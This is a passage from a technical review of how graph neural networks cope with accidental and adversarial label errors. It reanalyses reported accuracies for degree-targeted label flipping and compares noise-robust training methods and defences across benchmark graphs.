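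Feature averaging helps less when more labels are false. Increasing the number of averaging rounds from zero to sixteen gained 25 points on LastFM at a flipping rate of 10%, but only 12 points at 50%. On PubMed, the gain shrank from 19 points to 5.

A few rounds of label averaging work better than none or many. With 10% of Cora's labels flipped, accuracy was 62.3% with no label averaging, 68.9% with four rounds and 61.3% with sixteen. After many rounds, each label estimate depends on distant papers, which more often belong to other subjects, so averaging starts to replace correct labels with wrong ones.

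They also varied the feature budget from 1 to 100 while holding each attack at 10%. In the injection test, accuracy generally rose with the budget until about 20 or 30, then levelled off. They suggest that beyond this point the attack and the model's limits matter more than the privacy noise. They plot the results for flipped labels without giving numbers.

### Linear losses and spreading errors

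Accuracy fell in proportion to the number of flipped labels, which Varun and colleagues take as a sign that the attack works. They say the false labels spread through the graph. If this spreading were the main cause, though, accuracy should not fall linearly.

When labels travel along edges, each node's label counts once for every edge the node has. If the 10% of nodes with the most edges hold 40% of all edge ends, flipping their labels would falsify about 40% of the labels that neighbours collect. Flipping the next 10% would add less because those nodes have fewer edges. Accuracy should therefore drop steeply at first, then more gently as the attacker moves on to nodes with fewer edges.

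That isn't what happened. The table below shows the accuracy lost for each additional 1% of nodes flipped. The baseline is the score with 10% new nodes, because those runs used the same settings as the flipping runs and injecting nodes did little harm.

| Graph | First 10% of nodes | From 10% to 30% | From 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| PubMed | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
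| Facebook | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LastFM | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On PubMed and Facebook, flipping labels in the top tenth of nodes by degree did the least harm per label. On Cora and LastFM, it did about as much harm per label as flipping those of the next-ranked nodes. Flipping a high-degree node's label seems to have helped the attacker no more than flipping an ordinary node's label.

Varun and colleagues didn't run a control with the same number of random flips, which is the only way to show directly whether choosing nodes by degree does more damage. The original paper, by Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, has something close to that control. At a label budget of 2, the scrambler alone makes about 45% of Cora's labels wrong at random, and GraphSAGE still reaches 78.4% accuracy on clean test labels. When Varun and colleagues flipped 50% of labels by degree, the GCN on the same graph scored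 39.7%.

If targeting by degree explains that gap, its effect is nearly 40 points, whereas in the earlier comparisons it was usually less than four and never as much as ten. On Cora, Kumar and Hemachandra's plain GCN still scored 57.1% with 45% of labels wrong and most of the errors on hubs. That is better than the private GCN did with 30% flipped, even though the plain GCN had no label denoising and about as many training labels.

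These comparisons are loose. The private GCN also had noisy features, and theirs did not. During training, the original server also corrects for the known rate at which its scrambler changes labels, but it can't correct for an undetected attacker. Even so, the gap is large enough to need another explanation.

### What an undamaged model would score

The flipping rates here are shares of all nodes, including test nodes. By default, Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez's public code randomly assigns half of the nodes to training, a quarter to validation and a quarter to testing. With that split, about 68 of the 271 labels flipped in a 10% attack on Cora would belong to test papers. Varun and colleagues don't say whether they restored the true labels before scoring the model.

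Suppose they did not, and suppose the attack did no damage at all to the model. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy against the true labels, $r$ the flipping rate and $C$ the number of classes. An unflipped test label agrees with the model with probability $a$. A flipped one agrees only if the model was wrong anyway and happened to choose the same wrong class, which has a probability of about $(1-a)/(C-1)$. The measured accuracy is therefore

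$$a(1-r) + (1-a)\frac{r}{C-1}$$

This is linear in $r$. For PubMed, with $a = 0.80$ and three classes, it gives 73%, 59% and 45% at the three rates, compared with reported scores of 74.0%, 59.6% and 45.1%.

Varun and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but it needs only their published numbers and the class counts. The result depends on the choice of $a$. Their scores without an attack come from runs with a feature budget of 8, so they don't quite match the flipping runs, which had a budget of 1. The runs with 10% new nodes match the flipping runs better. The next table shows the results with $a$ taken from each of these two sets of runs.

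| Graph | Flipping rate | Reported | Predicted from no-attack score | Predicted from 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10% | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Cora | 30% | 53.6 | 56.9 | 56.0 |
| Cora | 50% | 39.7 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| PubMed | 10% | 74.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| PubMed | 30% | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| PubMed | 50% | 45.1 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Facebook | 10% | 76.6 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| Facebook | 30% | 60.9 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
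| Facebook | 50% | 44.7 | 45.1 | 44.5 |
| LastFM | 10% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 67.2 |
| LastFM | 30% | 52.1 | 55.7 | 52.9 |
| LastFM | 50% | 36.6 | 40.5 | 38.6 |

With the first choice of $a$, the predictions are within about 3.4 points of the reported scores on Cora, PubMed and Facebook, and 3.7 to 4.8 points too high on LastFM. With the second, every prediction is within 2.4 points of the reported score.

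The formula also works when the model is poor. With no feature averaging, the GCN scored 55.6% on Cora with 10% new nodes. The formula predicts 50.8%, 41.1% and 31.5% for the three flipping rates, and the reported scores are 51.2%, 41.2% and 31.9%. Varun and colleagues report 60 scores for this attack with different amounts of feature averaging. The formula's predictions differ from these by less than one point on average and by 3.8 at most, and all 30 predictions for PubMed and Facebook are within 0.8. The formula also explains why averaging helps less at high flipping rates, since a more accurate model raises its score less when half of the labels it is scored against are false.

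None of this proves that the test labels were false. A damaged model scored on clean labels could have produced the same numbers, though this seems unlikely because it would have had to lose just the right amount of accuracy at every rate and on every graph. False test labels also remain possible. A score above 50% at a flipping rate of 50% would have ruled them out, because even a perfect model can't be expected to match more than half of the test labels if half of them are false. The highest score reported for the GCN at that rate is 45.1%.

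### What the formula leaves over

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate on flipped and unflipped nodes. If it is more accurate on hubs, flipping their test labels removes more correct answers than the formula predicts. GCNs usually do better on hubs in citation graphs, and Subramonian and colleagues found the same pattern in co-author and product graphs, though they didn't test Facebook or LastFM. The private system may widen this difference, because a hub averages a larger number of noisy reports, so its features start out less noisy.

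It is possible to work out how accurate the model would have to be on hubs. Let $a_h$ be its accuracy on the flipped nodes. The measured score becomes

$$a - r\,a_h + r\,\frac{1-a_h}{C-1}$$

On LastFM, with 10% of labels flipped and $a$ at 74.4%, an accuracy of about 83% on the best-connected tenth of users would explain the whole gap, which is plausible. But if $a$ is 78.6%, as in the run without an attack, even perfect accuracy on those users would lower the score only to 68.6%, still 2.4 points above the reported score. Part of the gap would then need another cause, such as damage to the model or the smaller feature budget.

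The results without label averaging give the best hint of real damage. These scores fall well below the values the formula gives, even when $a$ comes from injection runs also without label averaging. At a flipping rate of 50%, the shortfall is 8.8 points on Cora, 3.7 on PubMed, 5.8 on Facebook and 9.8 on LastFM. Two rounds of label averaging reduce it to 3.3 points or less on every graph. If the test labels were false, a likely explanation is that the flips harmed training by up to about 10 points and label averaging repaired most of the harm.

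At every flipping rate and on every graph, the GCN did better with two rounds of moving labels along the edges than with none. Whatever happened to the test labels, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors did their damage by spreading, because those rounds should have carried a hub's false label to its neighbours.

The original system's code is public, but its documented options don't include an attack, so we can't tell from it which labels Varun and colleagues used for scoring. It would take little work to repeat the experiment by training on the altered labels, scoring the same predictions against both the altered and the true test labels, and then doing the same with random flips. Comparing the two scores would separate damage to the model from the effect of altered test labels, and comparing the results with those from random flips would show how much of the damage to the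 model depends on node degree.

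## Training methods built for accidental label errors

Averaging labels along the edges seems to have repaired much of the damage in the private system. Many other methods train a graph neural network on labels that may be wrong. Most are meant for accidental errors, and their tests usually give every node the same chance of a wrong label, whatever its degree. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about hubs or an attacker's flips, and most of what follows about hubs is inferred from how each method works.

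### What a wrong label does to its neighbours

Wang and colleagues measured this in their 2024 benchmark, NoisyGL. They changed 30% of the labels to a random wrong class, then grouped the unlabelled nodes by the labels of their neighbours. The table shows the accuracy on each group for a plain GCN and for two methods described below, NRGNN and RTGNN.

| Unlabelled nodes with | GCN, Cora | NRGNN, Cora | RTGNN, Cora | GCN, Amazon-Photo |
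|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly labelled neighbour | 80.8 | 83.1 | 75.5 | 92.2 |
| No labelled neighbour | 72.0 | 81.3 | 73.4 | 89.8 |
| A wrongly labelled neighbour | 51.6 | 78.8 | 69.5 | 87.0 |

The wrong labels were chosen at random, so the gap between the first and last rows is mostly the effect of the wrong label. For a GCN on Cora, the gap is 29 points. A wrong label can harm any prediction through the shared weights, but a gap this large is good evidence that much of the harm is to neighbouring nodes. On Amazon-Photo, where the average degree is 31, the gap is only 5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to nodes in a dense graph usually having several labelled neighbours, which makes one wrong label matter less.

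If accuracy fell by 29 points among a mislabelled hub's neighbours, mislabelling a Cora paper with 50 unlabelled neighbours would cause about 15 extra errors, compared with about one for a paper with four. The estimate for the hub is probably too high, because a GCN gives a hub less weight at each neighbour than it gives an ordinary paper. The averages behind the estimate also come mostly from ordinary papers.

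Wang and colleagues also measured how often a GCN repeated the wrong labels it was trained on. With 50% uniform noise, it repeated 76% of them on Cora and 22% on Amazon-Computers, a product graph with an average degree of 36. With pairwise noise, the figures were 93% and 70%. A GCN may therefore resist a scattered error on a well-connected node better than one on an isolated node, though these graphs differ in more than their degrees.

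### Correcting the loss

GCNs usually train with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_{i\tilde{y}_i}$, where $p_{i\tilde{y}_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded class $\tilde{y}_i$ of node $i$. The loss is large when the model finds the recorded class unlikely. Loss correction allows for the chance that the record is wrong. It uses a table $T$ in which $T_{kc}$ is the probability that a node of class $k$ has the label $c$. The version known as forward correction replaces the loss with

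$$-\log \sum_k p_{ik}\,T_{k\tilde{y}_i}$$

The model now has to predict the label that people would record, mistakes included.

With 30% uniform noise on Cora's seven classes, $T$ has 0.7 on its diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. Suppose the model gives a paper's true class a probability of 94% and each of the other six 1%, but the recorded label is one of those six. The gradient that raises the wrong class's score has magnitude 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.11 under the corrected loss, which accounts for the chance that a label is wrong.

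Backward correction instead computes the loss for every class and combines these losses using weights from the inverse of $T$. Some of these weights are negative, which can make training unstable.

The hard part is finding $T$, since nobody knows the true classes. Zhuang and Al Hasan (2020), in *Deperturbation of Online Social Networks via Bayesian Label Transition*, estimate it by repeated guessing. They first train a GCN on the recorded labels. Then they draw a possible true class for each node $n$, choosing class $k$ with a probability proportional to

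$$p_{nk}\,\frac{\alpha_{y_n} + C_{ky_n}}{\sum_{k'}(\alpha_{k'} + C_{kk'})}$$

Here $y_n$ is the recorded label, and $C_{kk'}$ counts the other nodes with inferred class $k$ and recorded label $k'$. The constants $\alpha$ keep the estimates reasonable when counts are small. After each round, the method updates the counts and draws the classes again. Suppose a node is labelled B, and the GCN gives classes A and B equal probability. If 10% of the nodes currently assigned to A are labelled B, compared with 80% of those assigned to B, the method picks A with a probability of 11%.

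Zhuang and Al Hasan describe their method as a corrected loss, but their algorithm trains the GCN in the ordinary way and repairs its predictions afterwards. The algorithm also needs a recorded label for every test node, so it can't be used for the usual task on Cora.

Small training sets may have too few labels to estimate $T$. Cora has seven classes, so $T$ has 42 probabilities to estimate, and the usual training set has 140 labels. Wang and colleagues found that three methods of this kind typically learned a $T$ with almost nothing off the diagonal, which amounts to assuming that every label is right. With 30% uniform noise on Cora, a plain GCN scored 71.1%, forward correction 72.5% and backward correction 72.1%. On Amazon-Computers, the GCN scored 77.3%, while forward correction fell to 49.0% and backward correction to 30.2%.

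Even a perfect table wouldn't help much with mislabelled hubs, because it records error rates by class, not by degree. If an attacker flips the labels of the 14 best-connected papers out of 140, the table will show that about 10% of labels are wrong. The corrected loss then treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, although only the labels on those hubs are.

### Adding edges and pseudo-labels

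*NRGNN* (Dai, Aggarwal and Wang, 2021) gives nodes more labelled neighbours to reduce their dependence on any single wrong label. It trains three GCNs together. The first predicts missing edges, the second makes extra labels and the third does the final classification.

The edge predictor turns each node into a vector $z_i$ and scores a pair of nodes by $S_{ij} = \max(0, z_i \cdot z_j)$. Training pushes this score towards 1 for pairs with an edge and towards 0 for pairs without one:

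$$\mathcal{L}_E = \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big[(S_{ij}-1)^2 + \sum_n S_{in}^2\Big]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $n$ runs over 50 randomly chosen nodes that have no edge to it. NRGNN then links an unlabelled node to every labelled node with which it scores above 0.1. The second GCN trains on this denser graph and predicts classes for the unlabelled nodes. Predictions with a probability above 80% become pseudo-labels, which the method treats as real ones. It links unlabelled nodes to these as well, and the final GCN trains on all the labels and edges. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_G + \alpha\mathcal{L}_E + \beta\mathcal{L}_P$, where $\mathcal{L}_G$ and $\mathcal{L}_P$ are the cross-entropy losses of the final and second GCNs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

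It isn't obvious that links to labels that may be wrong should help. Dai and colleagues prove that they do, on average, if the labels are reliable enough. Suppose an unlabelled neighbour of the right class supports that class with a score of 0.6, a correctly labelled one with 0.9 and a mislabelled one with 0.1. Adding a similar labelled neighbour then helps if its label is right with a probability above

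$$\frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.625$$

A preliminary test linked papers with similar words instead of using an edge predictor. With 30% of Cora's labels wrong, links from unlabelled to labelled papers raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.5%, while links between unlabelled papers made almost no difference. With 20% uniform noise, the full method raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.4% on Cora, from 64.9% to 70.1% on Citeseer, from 77.3% to 80.0% on PubMed and from 71.0% to 80.8% on DBLP, a graph of computer science papers. These tests used labels for 5% of the nodes on Cora and Citeseer and 1% on PubMed and DBLP.

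Wang and colleagues' results suggest that NRGNN works by limiting the effect of a wrong label on neighbouring papers. On Cora, NRGNN was 4 points less accurate on papers next to a wrong label than on papers next to a correct one, while the plain GCN was 29 points less accurate.

Hubs could weaken this protection, but these experiments don't test whether they do. A GCN tends to give hubs longer vectors, and the edge predictor multiplies vectors without first scaling them to equal length. A mislabelled hub might therefore pass the threshold with more unlabelled nodes than an ordinary paper would, and mislead them. Training against random pairs counteracts this effect but may not remove it. If the new links go mostly to hubs whose labels are all wrong, the chance that a linked label is right can fall below 62.5% even though 90% of all labels are correct.

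The pseudo-labels could also spread the hub's wrong label. If a paper's only labelled neighbour is the hub, NRGNN may predict the hub's wrong class for it with a probability above 80%. NRGNN would then treat the prediction as a known label and link other papers to that paper. A neighbour of the hub that also has several correctly labelled neighbours should be safe, because their labels outweigh the hub's.

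### Pairs, sorted labels and altered copies

PI-GNN, published in 2023, adds a question that doesn't depend on the recorded labels: do two nodes belong to the same class? It takes the edges as a first answer, estimates how far to trust each one, and uses the result to steer the classifier. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} \ell(s_{ij}, a_{ij})$$

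where $s_{ij}$ is how similar the model makes nodes $i$ and $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the estimate of whether they share a class, and $\ell$ penalises a mismatch. A hub appears in many pairs but has only one label. Its 50 neighbours may therefore keep its vector close to theirs despite the wrong label, provided most of them have other evidence about their class. A neighbour with no other edges appears mainly in a pair with the hub, and agreement between the two doesn't help if the hub is already on the wrong side.

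RTGNN, also from 2023, builds on NRGNN but sorts the labels first. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn labels that fit a general pattern before they memorise exceptions. Labels with a small loss early in training count as clean. If a label has a large loss and the model is confident of another class, the method replaces it, and it gives the remaining doubtful labels less weight. A simplified version of its loss is

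$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(p_i, y_i) + \sum_{\text{corrected}} \ell(p_i, \hat{y}_i) + \sum_{\text{doubtful}} w_i\,\ell(p_i, y_i)$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ for the replacement label and weights $w_i$ below 1. Further terms keep its predictions consistent and make use of pseudo-labels.

Kim and colleagues tested how well the loss identifies wrong labels, using labeling mistakes made by a language model. They measured the chance that a wrong label has a larger loss than a correct one, so random guessing would score 50%. A GCN's loss averaged over training scored 78.0% on Cora-ML and 63.8% on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles. The loss at the best single point in training scored 73.1% on WikiCS, but these scores vary a lot during training, and a defender doesn't know in advance which point to use.

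Sorting by loss could miss wrong labels on hubs. Subramonian and colleagues found that a GCN's loss falls faster on high-degree nodes than on low-degree ones. If that also holds for wrong labels, a mislabelled hub could reach a small loss early and be mistaken for clean. But their nodes had ordinary labels, and a hub's neighbours may keep the loss on a wrong label high. Plotting the early loss of wrong labels against degree could settle this.

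Contrastive training learns from the graph itself. The usual method makes two altered copies of the graph, for example by deleting some edges or hiding some features. The model then learns to recognise each node across the copies by minimising

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z'_j)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the vectors of node $i$ in the two copies, sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar nodes from dissimilar ones. A wrong label can't affect this loss, since no labels enter it. CRGNN (2024) adds a term that draws neighbours together, and it applies the ordinary loss only to nodes whose predictions agree in both copies.

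That last rule may favour hubs. Deleting a few edges hardly changes the average over 50 neighbours, so the predictions for a hub will usually agree, and CRGNN will usually keep its label even if it is wrong. The same deletion can completely disconnect a paper that has only one citation.

### Looking for labels that contradict their surroundings

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, try to find the wrong labels and repair them. Their method, ICGNN, starts from a table of how strongly nodes influence each other:

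$$R = \epsilon\,(I - (1-\epsilon)\hat{A})^{-1}$$

With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.85$, each further step along the edges multiplies the influence by 0.15, so nearly all of it comes from close by. The contradiction score of labelled node $i$ adds up the average influence from labelled nodes of every other class:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{c \neq y_i} \frac{1}{|V_c|} \sum_{k \in V_c} R_{ki}$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes labelled $c$. ICGNN computes a second score on another graph, in which each labelled node links to the five labelled nodes with the most similar vectors, and averages the two. It then fits a pair of bell curves to the scores. The probability $b_i$ that a score belongs to the lower curve is the method's confidence that the label is right.

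For a doubtful label $y_i$, ICGNN trains on the mixture $b_i y_i + (1-b_i)h_i$, where $h_i$ summarises the predictions for nearby nodes. If the influences add up to 1 and every nearby node is predicted with certainty to belong to the same class, $h_i$ still gives that class only about 31% on Cora and each of the other six about 11%. ICGNN also uses such summaries as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes.

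The table compares it with a plain GCN when 20% of the labels are wrong, using the same small shares of labelled nodes as Dai and colleagues.

| Graph | GCN, uniform | ICGNN, uniform | GCN, pairwise | ICGNN, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 80.3 | 87.4 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Amazon-Photo | 82.2 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 86.3 |
| Cora | 70.3 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| PubMed | 77.3 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
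| DBLP | 71.0 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 80.2 |
| Citeseer | 64.9 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 70.7 |

ICGNN's gains over a GCN are large, but under uniform noise it beat the best older method by only 0.2 to 2.0 points. The GCN baseline is also in some doubt. Ju and colleagues write that they re-ran every method, yet seven of their eight GCN results on the citation graphs match those in the NRGNN paper exactly, including the standard deviations. The eighth, for uniform noise on Cora, is 2.5 points lower.

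ICGNN kept most of its gain on Cora when its label-repair step was removed, scoring 78.7% under uniform noise, over 8 points above the GCN in the table. On ogbn-arxiv, ICGNN scored 28.3%, ahead of two older methods at 25.9% and 21.8%. Lingam and colleagues' GCN scored about 67% on that graph with 5% of training labels flipped at random. The two tests used different noise and probably different numbers of labels, but the gap is a reason for caution about large graphs.

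Ju and colleagues also prove that wrong labels score higher than correct ones if the average influence on each node from its true class is above one half. This condition can't be met with several labels per class, because the proof assumes that all the influences on a node sum to 1. With Cora's 19 or so labels per class, the average can't exceed about 0.05. The bell curves are a practical substitute for this guarantee.

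By this reasoning, a hub's wrong label should often be easy to find, since hubs are more likely than other nodes to have neighbours whose labels conflict with it. The exception is a hub whose neighbours are all unlabelled papers with no other links. Only the feature-based score can reveal the error in that case, because there are no nearby labels to compare, and the wrong label also has the most influence there.

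### Testing whether a neighbourhood looks tidier without a node

Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, judge a label by its effect on the neighbours. They measure how mixed the classes around a node are by their entropy, which is 0 when all the neighbours share a class and highest when every class is equally common. Uniform noise at rate $p$ changes the expected share $l_c$ of class $c$ among a node's neighbours to

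$$l_c\left(1 - \frac{pC}{C-1}\right) + \frac{p}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With seven classes and 30% noise, a class that makes up 80% of the neighbourhood falls to 57%, and the entropy rises.

LENS first trains a GCN on the noisy labels and uses its predictions to fill in the missing ones. To find wrong labels, it then removes each node in turn and checks whether the entropy around that node's neighbours falls. One version marks the node's label as wrong if the entropy falls for more than half of the neighbours, while another decides by the sum of the changes. LENS then discards the marked labels and trains a second GCN on the rest.

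If a paper has three neighbours labelled A and one labelled B, the entropy of its neighbours' labels is 0.56. Removing the B neighbour lowers the entropy to 0, which is evidence against the B label. Removing one of the A neighbours raises it.

Correct labels in mixed neighbourhoods can fail the same test. In a trial on Cora with 40% uniform noise, the voting version of LENS flagged 867 of 1,050 wrong labels, but also 213 of 1,658 correct ones. Kumar and Hemachandra therefore added a check that exempts any node whose neighbourhood is very mixed. The next table gives accuracy for a plain GCN, then for the voting version.

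| Graph | Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Uniform | 86.1 / 86.8 | 85.2 / 85.9 | 84.3 / 85.8 | 81.3 / 82.6 | 79.3 / 81.3 |
| Cora | Pairwise | 85.1 / 86.3 | 80.6 / 83.6 | 73.8 / 78.9 | 63.1 / 71.9 | |
| Citeseer | Uniform | 77.5 / 77.3 | 76.3 / 76.4 | 75.1 / 75.2 | 72.4 / 74.5 | 70.7 / 72.0 |
| Citeseer | Pairwise | 77.7 / 77.3 | 75.4 / 76.0 | 70.0 / 74.1 | 60.5 / 65.7 | |
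| Amazon-Photo | Uniform | 91.1 / 91.6 | 90.1 / 91.1 | 87.6 / 90.4 | 85.7 / 89.0 | 81.9 / 86.7 |
| Amazon-Photo | Pairwise | 90.8 / 91.0 | 85.2 / 89.8 | 79.0 / 86.5 | 67.5 / 77.7 | |

LENS gains little when errors are few and scattered, but up to 10 points when many errors favour one class. On Cora it took 0.25 seconds, compared with 15.75 for NRGNN and 25.24 for RTGNN. It also beat the plain model in nearly every setting on four more graphs, including two with low homophily. On DBLP it did worse than NRGNN under uniform noise (74.3% against 77.4% at a noise rate of 20%), partly because NRGNN beats a GCN there even when all the labels are correct.

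Degree appears explicitly in one of their proofs. With probability $1-\delta$, the actual entropy around a node of degree $d$ differs from the entropy of its expected class shares by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2d}}\,\ln(C-1) + \ln 2$$

The limit shrinks as degree grows, so the signal is more dependable around hubs. For Cora at 95% probability, the limit is 1.05 at degree 100. At degree 8 or below, it exceeds the highest possible entropy, 1.95, so it guarantees nothing. Most papers in Cora are in that range.

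However, LENS scores a hub using the neighbourhoods of its neighbours, which may be small. In the earlier label propagation example, a mislabelled hub had eight neighbours. When each neighbour also touched two correctly labelled nodes, the wrong label changed no predictions, yet LENS would count all eight neighbours against the hub, because removing it leaves neighbourhoods whose labels agree. When the hub was each neighbour's only contact, the wrong label changed all eight predictions, but LENS would not detect the error because the entropy of each neighbourhood is already 0.

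The theory behind LENS also assumes that label noise is the same for every node. Kumar and Hemachandra point out that entropy can fall when the noise depends on the node, for example if nine neighbours in class A keep their labels and a tenth, in class B, is relabelled A. Degree-targeted flipping depends on the node in this way, and so does the noise in their 2025 model where errors concentrate on high-degree nodes.

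### When a plain GCN does better

Wang and colleagues built the NoisyGL benchmark because every team had tested its method on different data. They ran ten methods made for graphs and seven made for other data on eight graphs, with wrong labels in both the training and validation sets. The general methods rarely helped. On every graph except Flickr, a social network with low homophily, at least one graph method reliably beat a GCN, but no method did so on all eight. NRGNN clearly beat it on Cora, Citeseer and DBLP but not on the other five. RNCGLN took 67 times as long as a GCN on Cora and nearly 3,000 times as long on DBLP.

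The 2025 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, BeGIN, has ten graphs and six kinds of label noise. They compared 23 methods, including six ordinary models, on the hardest kind overall, a language model's labeling mistakes, and tuned each method separately for each graph. On the six graphs with higher homophily, a plain GCN averaged 60.5%, NRGNN 58.7%, RTGNN 56.1% and CRGNN 49.3%. PI-GNN ran out of memory on four of these graphs. The best method, CLNode, which trains on easy nodes before hard ones, averaged 62.9%.

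The next table compares the same methods across three studies. Ju and colleagues and Kumar and Hemachandra used Cora with 20% uniform noise, and Kim and colleagues used Cora-ML, where the language model had mislabeled 30.6% of nodes.

| Method | Ju and colleagues | Kumar and Hemachandra | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 70.3 | 85.2 | 71.5 |
| NRGNN | 80.0 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| PI-GNN | | 81.2 | 73.3 |
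| RTGNN | 79.1 | 80.2 | 69.7 |
| CRGNN | 79.1 | | 74.7 |
| ICGNN | 80.9 | | |
| LENS | | 85.9 | |

NRGNN scores about 10 points higher than a GCN in the first column and about 3 points lower in each of the others. The scores of NRGNN and RTGNN barely change between the first two columns, while the GCN's rises by 15 points. The most likely reason is that Kumar and Hemachandra trained on many more labels, so extra edges and pseudo-labels help less. This may not fully explain the difference, because Dai and colleagues found that NRGNN's lead shrank only slightly as the labelled share of Cora rose from 2.5% to 10%.

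The kind of error also matters, because ICGNN and LENS look for labels that disagree with those of neighbouring nodes. Kim and colleagues found that in graphs with high homophily, mislabelled nodes disagree with their neighbours more than correctly labelled ones do. On Washington, a graph of 229 web pages with low homophily, the mislabelled pages agreed with their neighbours more than the correctly labelled ones did. A method that relies on neighbours' labels would tend to keep the wrong labels there and discard correct ones.

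GraphSAGE, which has no special defence, had the best average accuracy across all ten graphs in BeGIN, at 59.7%, compared with 55.6% for NRGNN and 51.6% for a GCN. It also lost less accuracy than a GCN when the 2025 noise model moved errors to hubs, so changing the model may help at least as much as changing the training method.

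## Defences built for flips chosen by an attacker

Few training methods for graph neural networks are designed to resist label flips chosen by an attacker. Two that are designed for this are CP, which appeared in 2020 alongside the LafAK attack, and CoLAT, from 2026. CP has done little better than an ordinary GCN in later tests. CoLAT recovers much of the accuracy lost to computed flips, but its developers didn't test it on flipped labels of high-degree nodes, and the way it scores labels could make it miss them.

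### Learning communities as well as classes

CP grew out of an observation by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*. Under attack, a GCN's accuracy on its training labels hardly changed, because it was fitting the false labels as well as the true ones, while its validation accuracy fell further behind. They argue that GCNs are vulnerable largely because they overfit to the flipped nodes.

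*图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御* (张, 2021), a summary by the lead author, Mengmei Zhang, gives an example from Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs. With 40 labelled blogs, four computed flips lowered a GCN's test accuracy by about 29%, while random flips lowered it by about 2.5% on average.

CP adds a second task that doesn't use the labels. It first turns every node into a vector with an existing method such as DeepWalk, which gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear on the same random walks. A clustering algorithm then sorts the nodes into groups, or communities. The GCN has to predict both the class and the community of a node, using the same lower layers for both and a separate final layer for each. *Towards Trustworthy Hypergraph Neural Networks under Label Noise* (2026), which adapts CP to graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, writes the loss as

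$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual loss on the recorded labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$ is the same kind of loss on the communities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3.

Flipping a label doesn't change a node's community. If the GCN adjusts its shared layers to fit one false label, and this makes the paper look unlike the rest of its community, the second loss rises and counteracts the adjustment. This defence should work best when communities correspond to classes.

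The second loss, though, doesn't depend on which class a community belongs to. Suppose a community contains 20 labelled papers of one class and the attacker moves 14 of them to the same wrong class. The final layer can then assign the whole community to the wrong class without raising the community loss.

In the original tests, CP made GCNs substantially more accurate under LafAK's flips. It did better than both a model designed for altered edges and features and a method that relabels suspicious nodes based on similar ones. The gain was smallest on PubMed, perhaps because its communities are less distinct.

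Bissessur and colleagues ran CP against the same attack in 2026 and got a different result. With 10% of labels flipped, CP helped only on PubMed, where it scored 72.3% compared with 67.9% for an undefended GCN. It scored 73.4% on Cora-ML, compared with 73.7% for the GCN, and 59.3% on Citeseer, compared with 64.8%. With 30% flipped, it was slightly worse than the GCN on all three graphs. The results may differ partly because the newer test also falsified the validation labels, which the tests of attacks before 2024 left correct.

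CP does little against random errors either. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Cora with 30% uniform noise, it scored 51.5% on papers next to a wrong label, almost exactly the same as a plain GCN.

### Forty per cent noise and ten per cent flips

Lingam and colleagues included CP in their 2024 tests, as well as RTGNN, which sorts labels by their early loss. RTGNN's developers had reported that it recovers well from pairwise noise at rates of up to 40%. But Lingam and colleagues found that their attacks had a "debilitating effect" on RTGNN with only 10% of labels flipped.

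The two percentages are closer than they look. Pairwise noise at 40% flips 40% of the labels in every class. A two-class attack puts all its flips into two classes, so the 14 flips in the earlier example make 35% of the training labels in those classes wrong, and the attacker chooses which ones. In those two classes, RTGNN may therefore have faced nearly as much noise as it was said to withstand, with the flips chosen to do more harm.

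Lingam and colleagues also ran degree-targeted flips that swapped labels between two classes against CP and RTGNN. They plot the results without giving numbers, but report that their computed attacks did more damage than the simpler ones across the models they tested.

AblationGCN, a defence against altered features, did no better. It comes with a proof that limited changes to node features can't alter certain predictions. On Cora-ML, the two-class linear attack reduced AblationGCN's accuracy from 79.2% to 66.3% with 10% of labels flipped and to 46.6% with 30%. An ordinary GCN scored 69.5% and 47.5% at the same rates.

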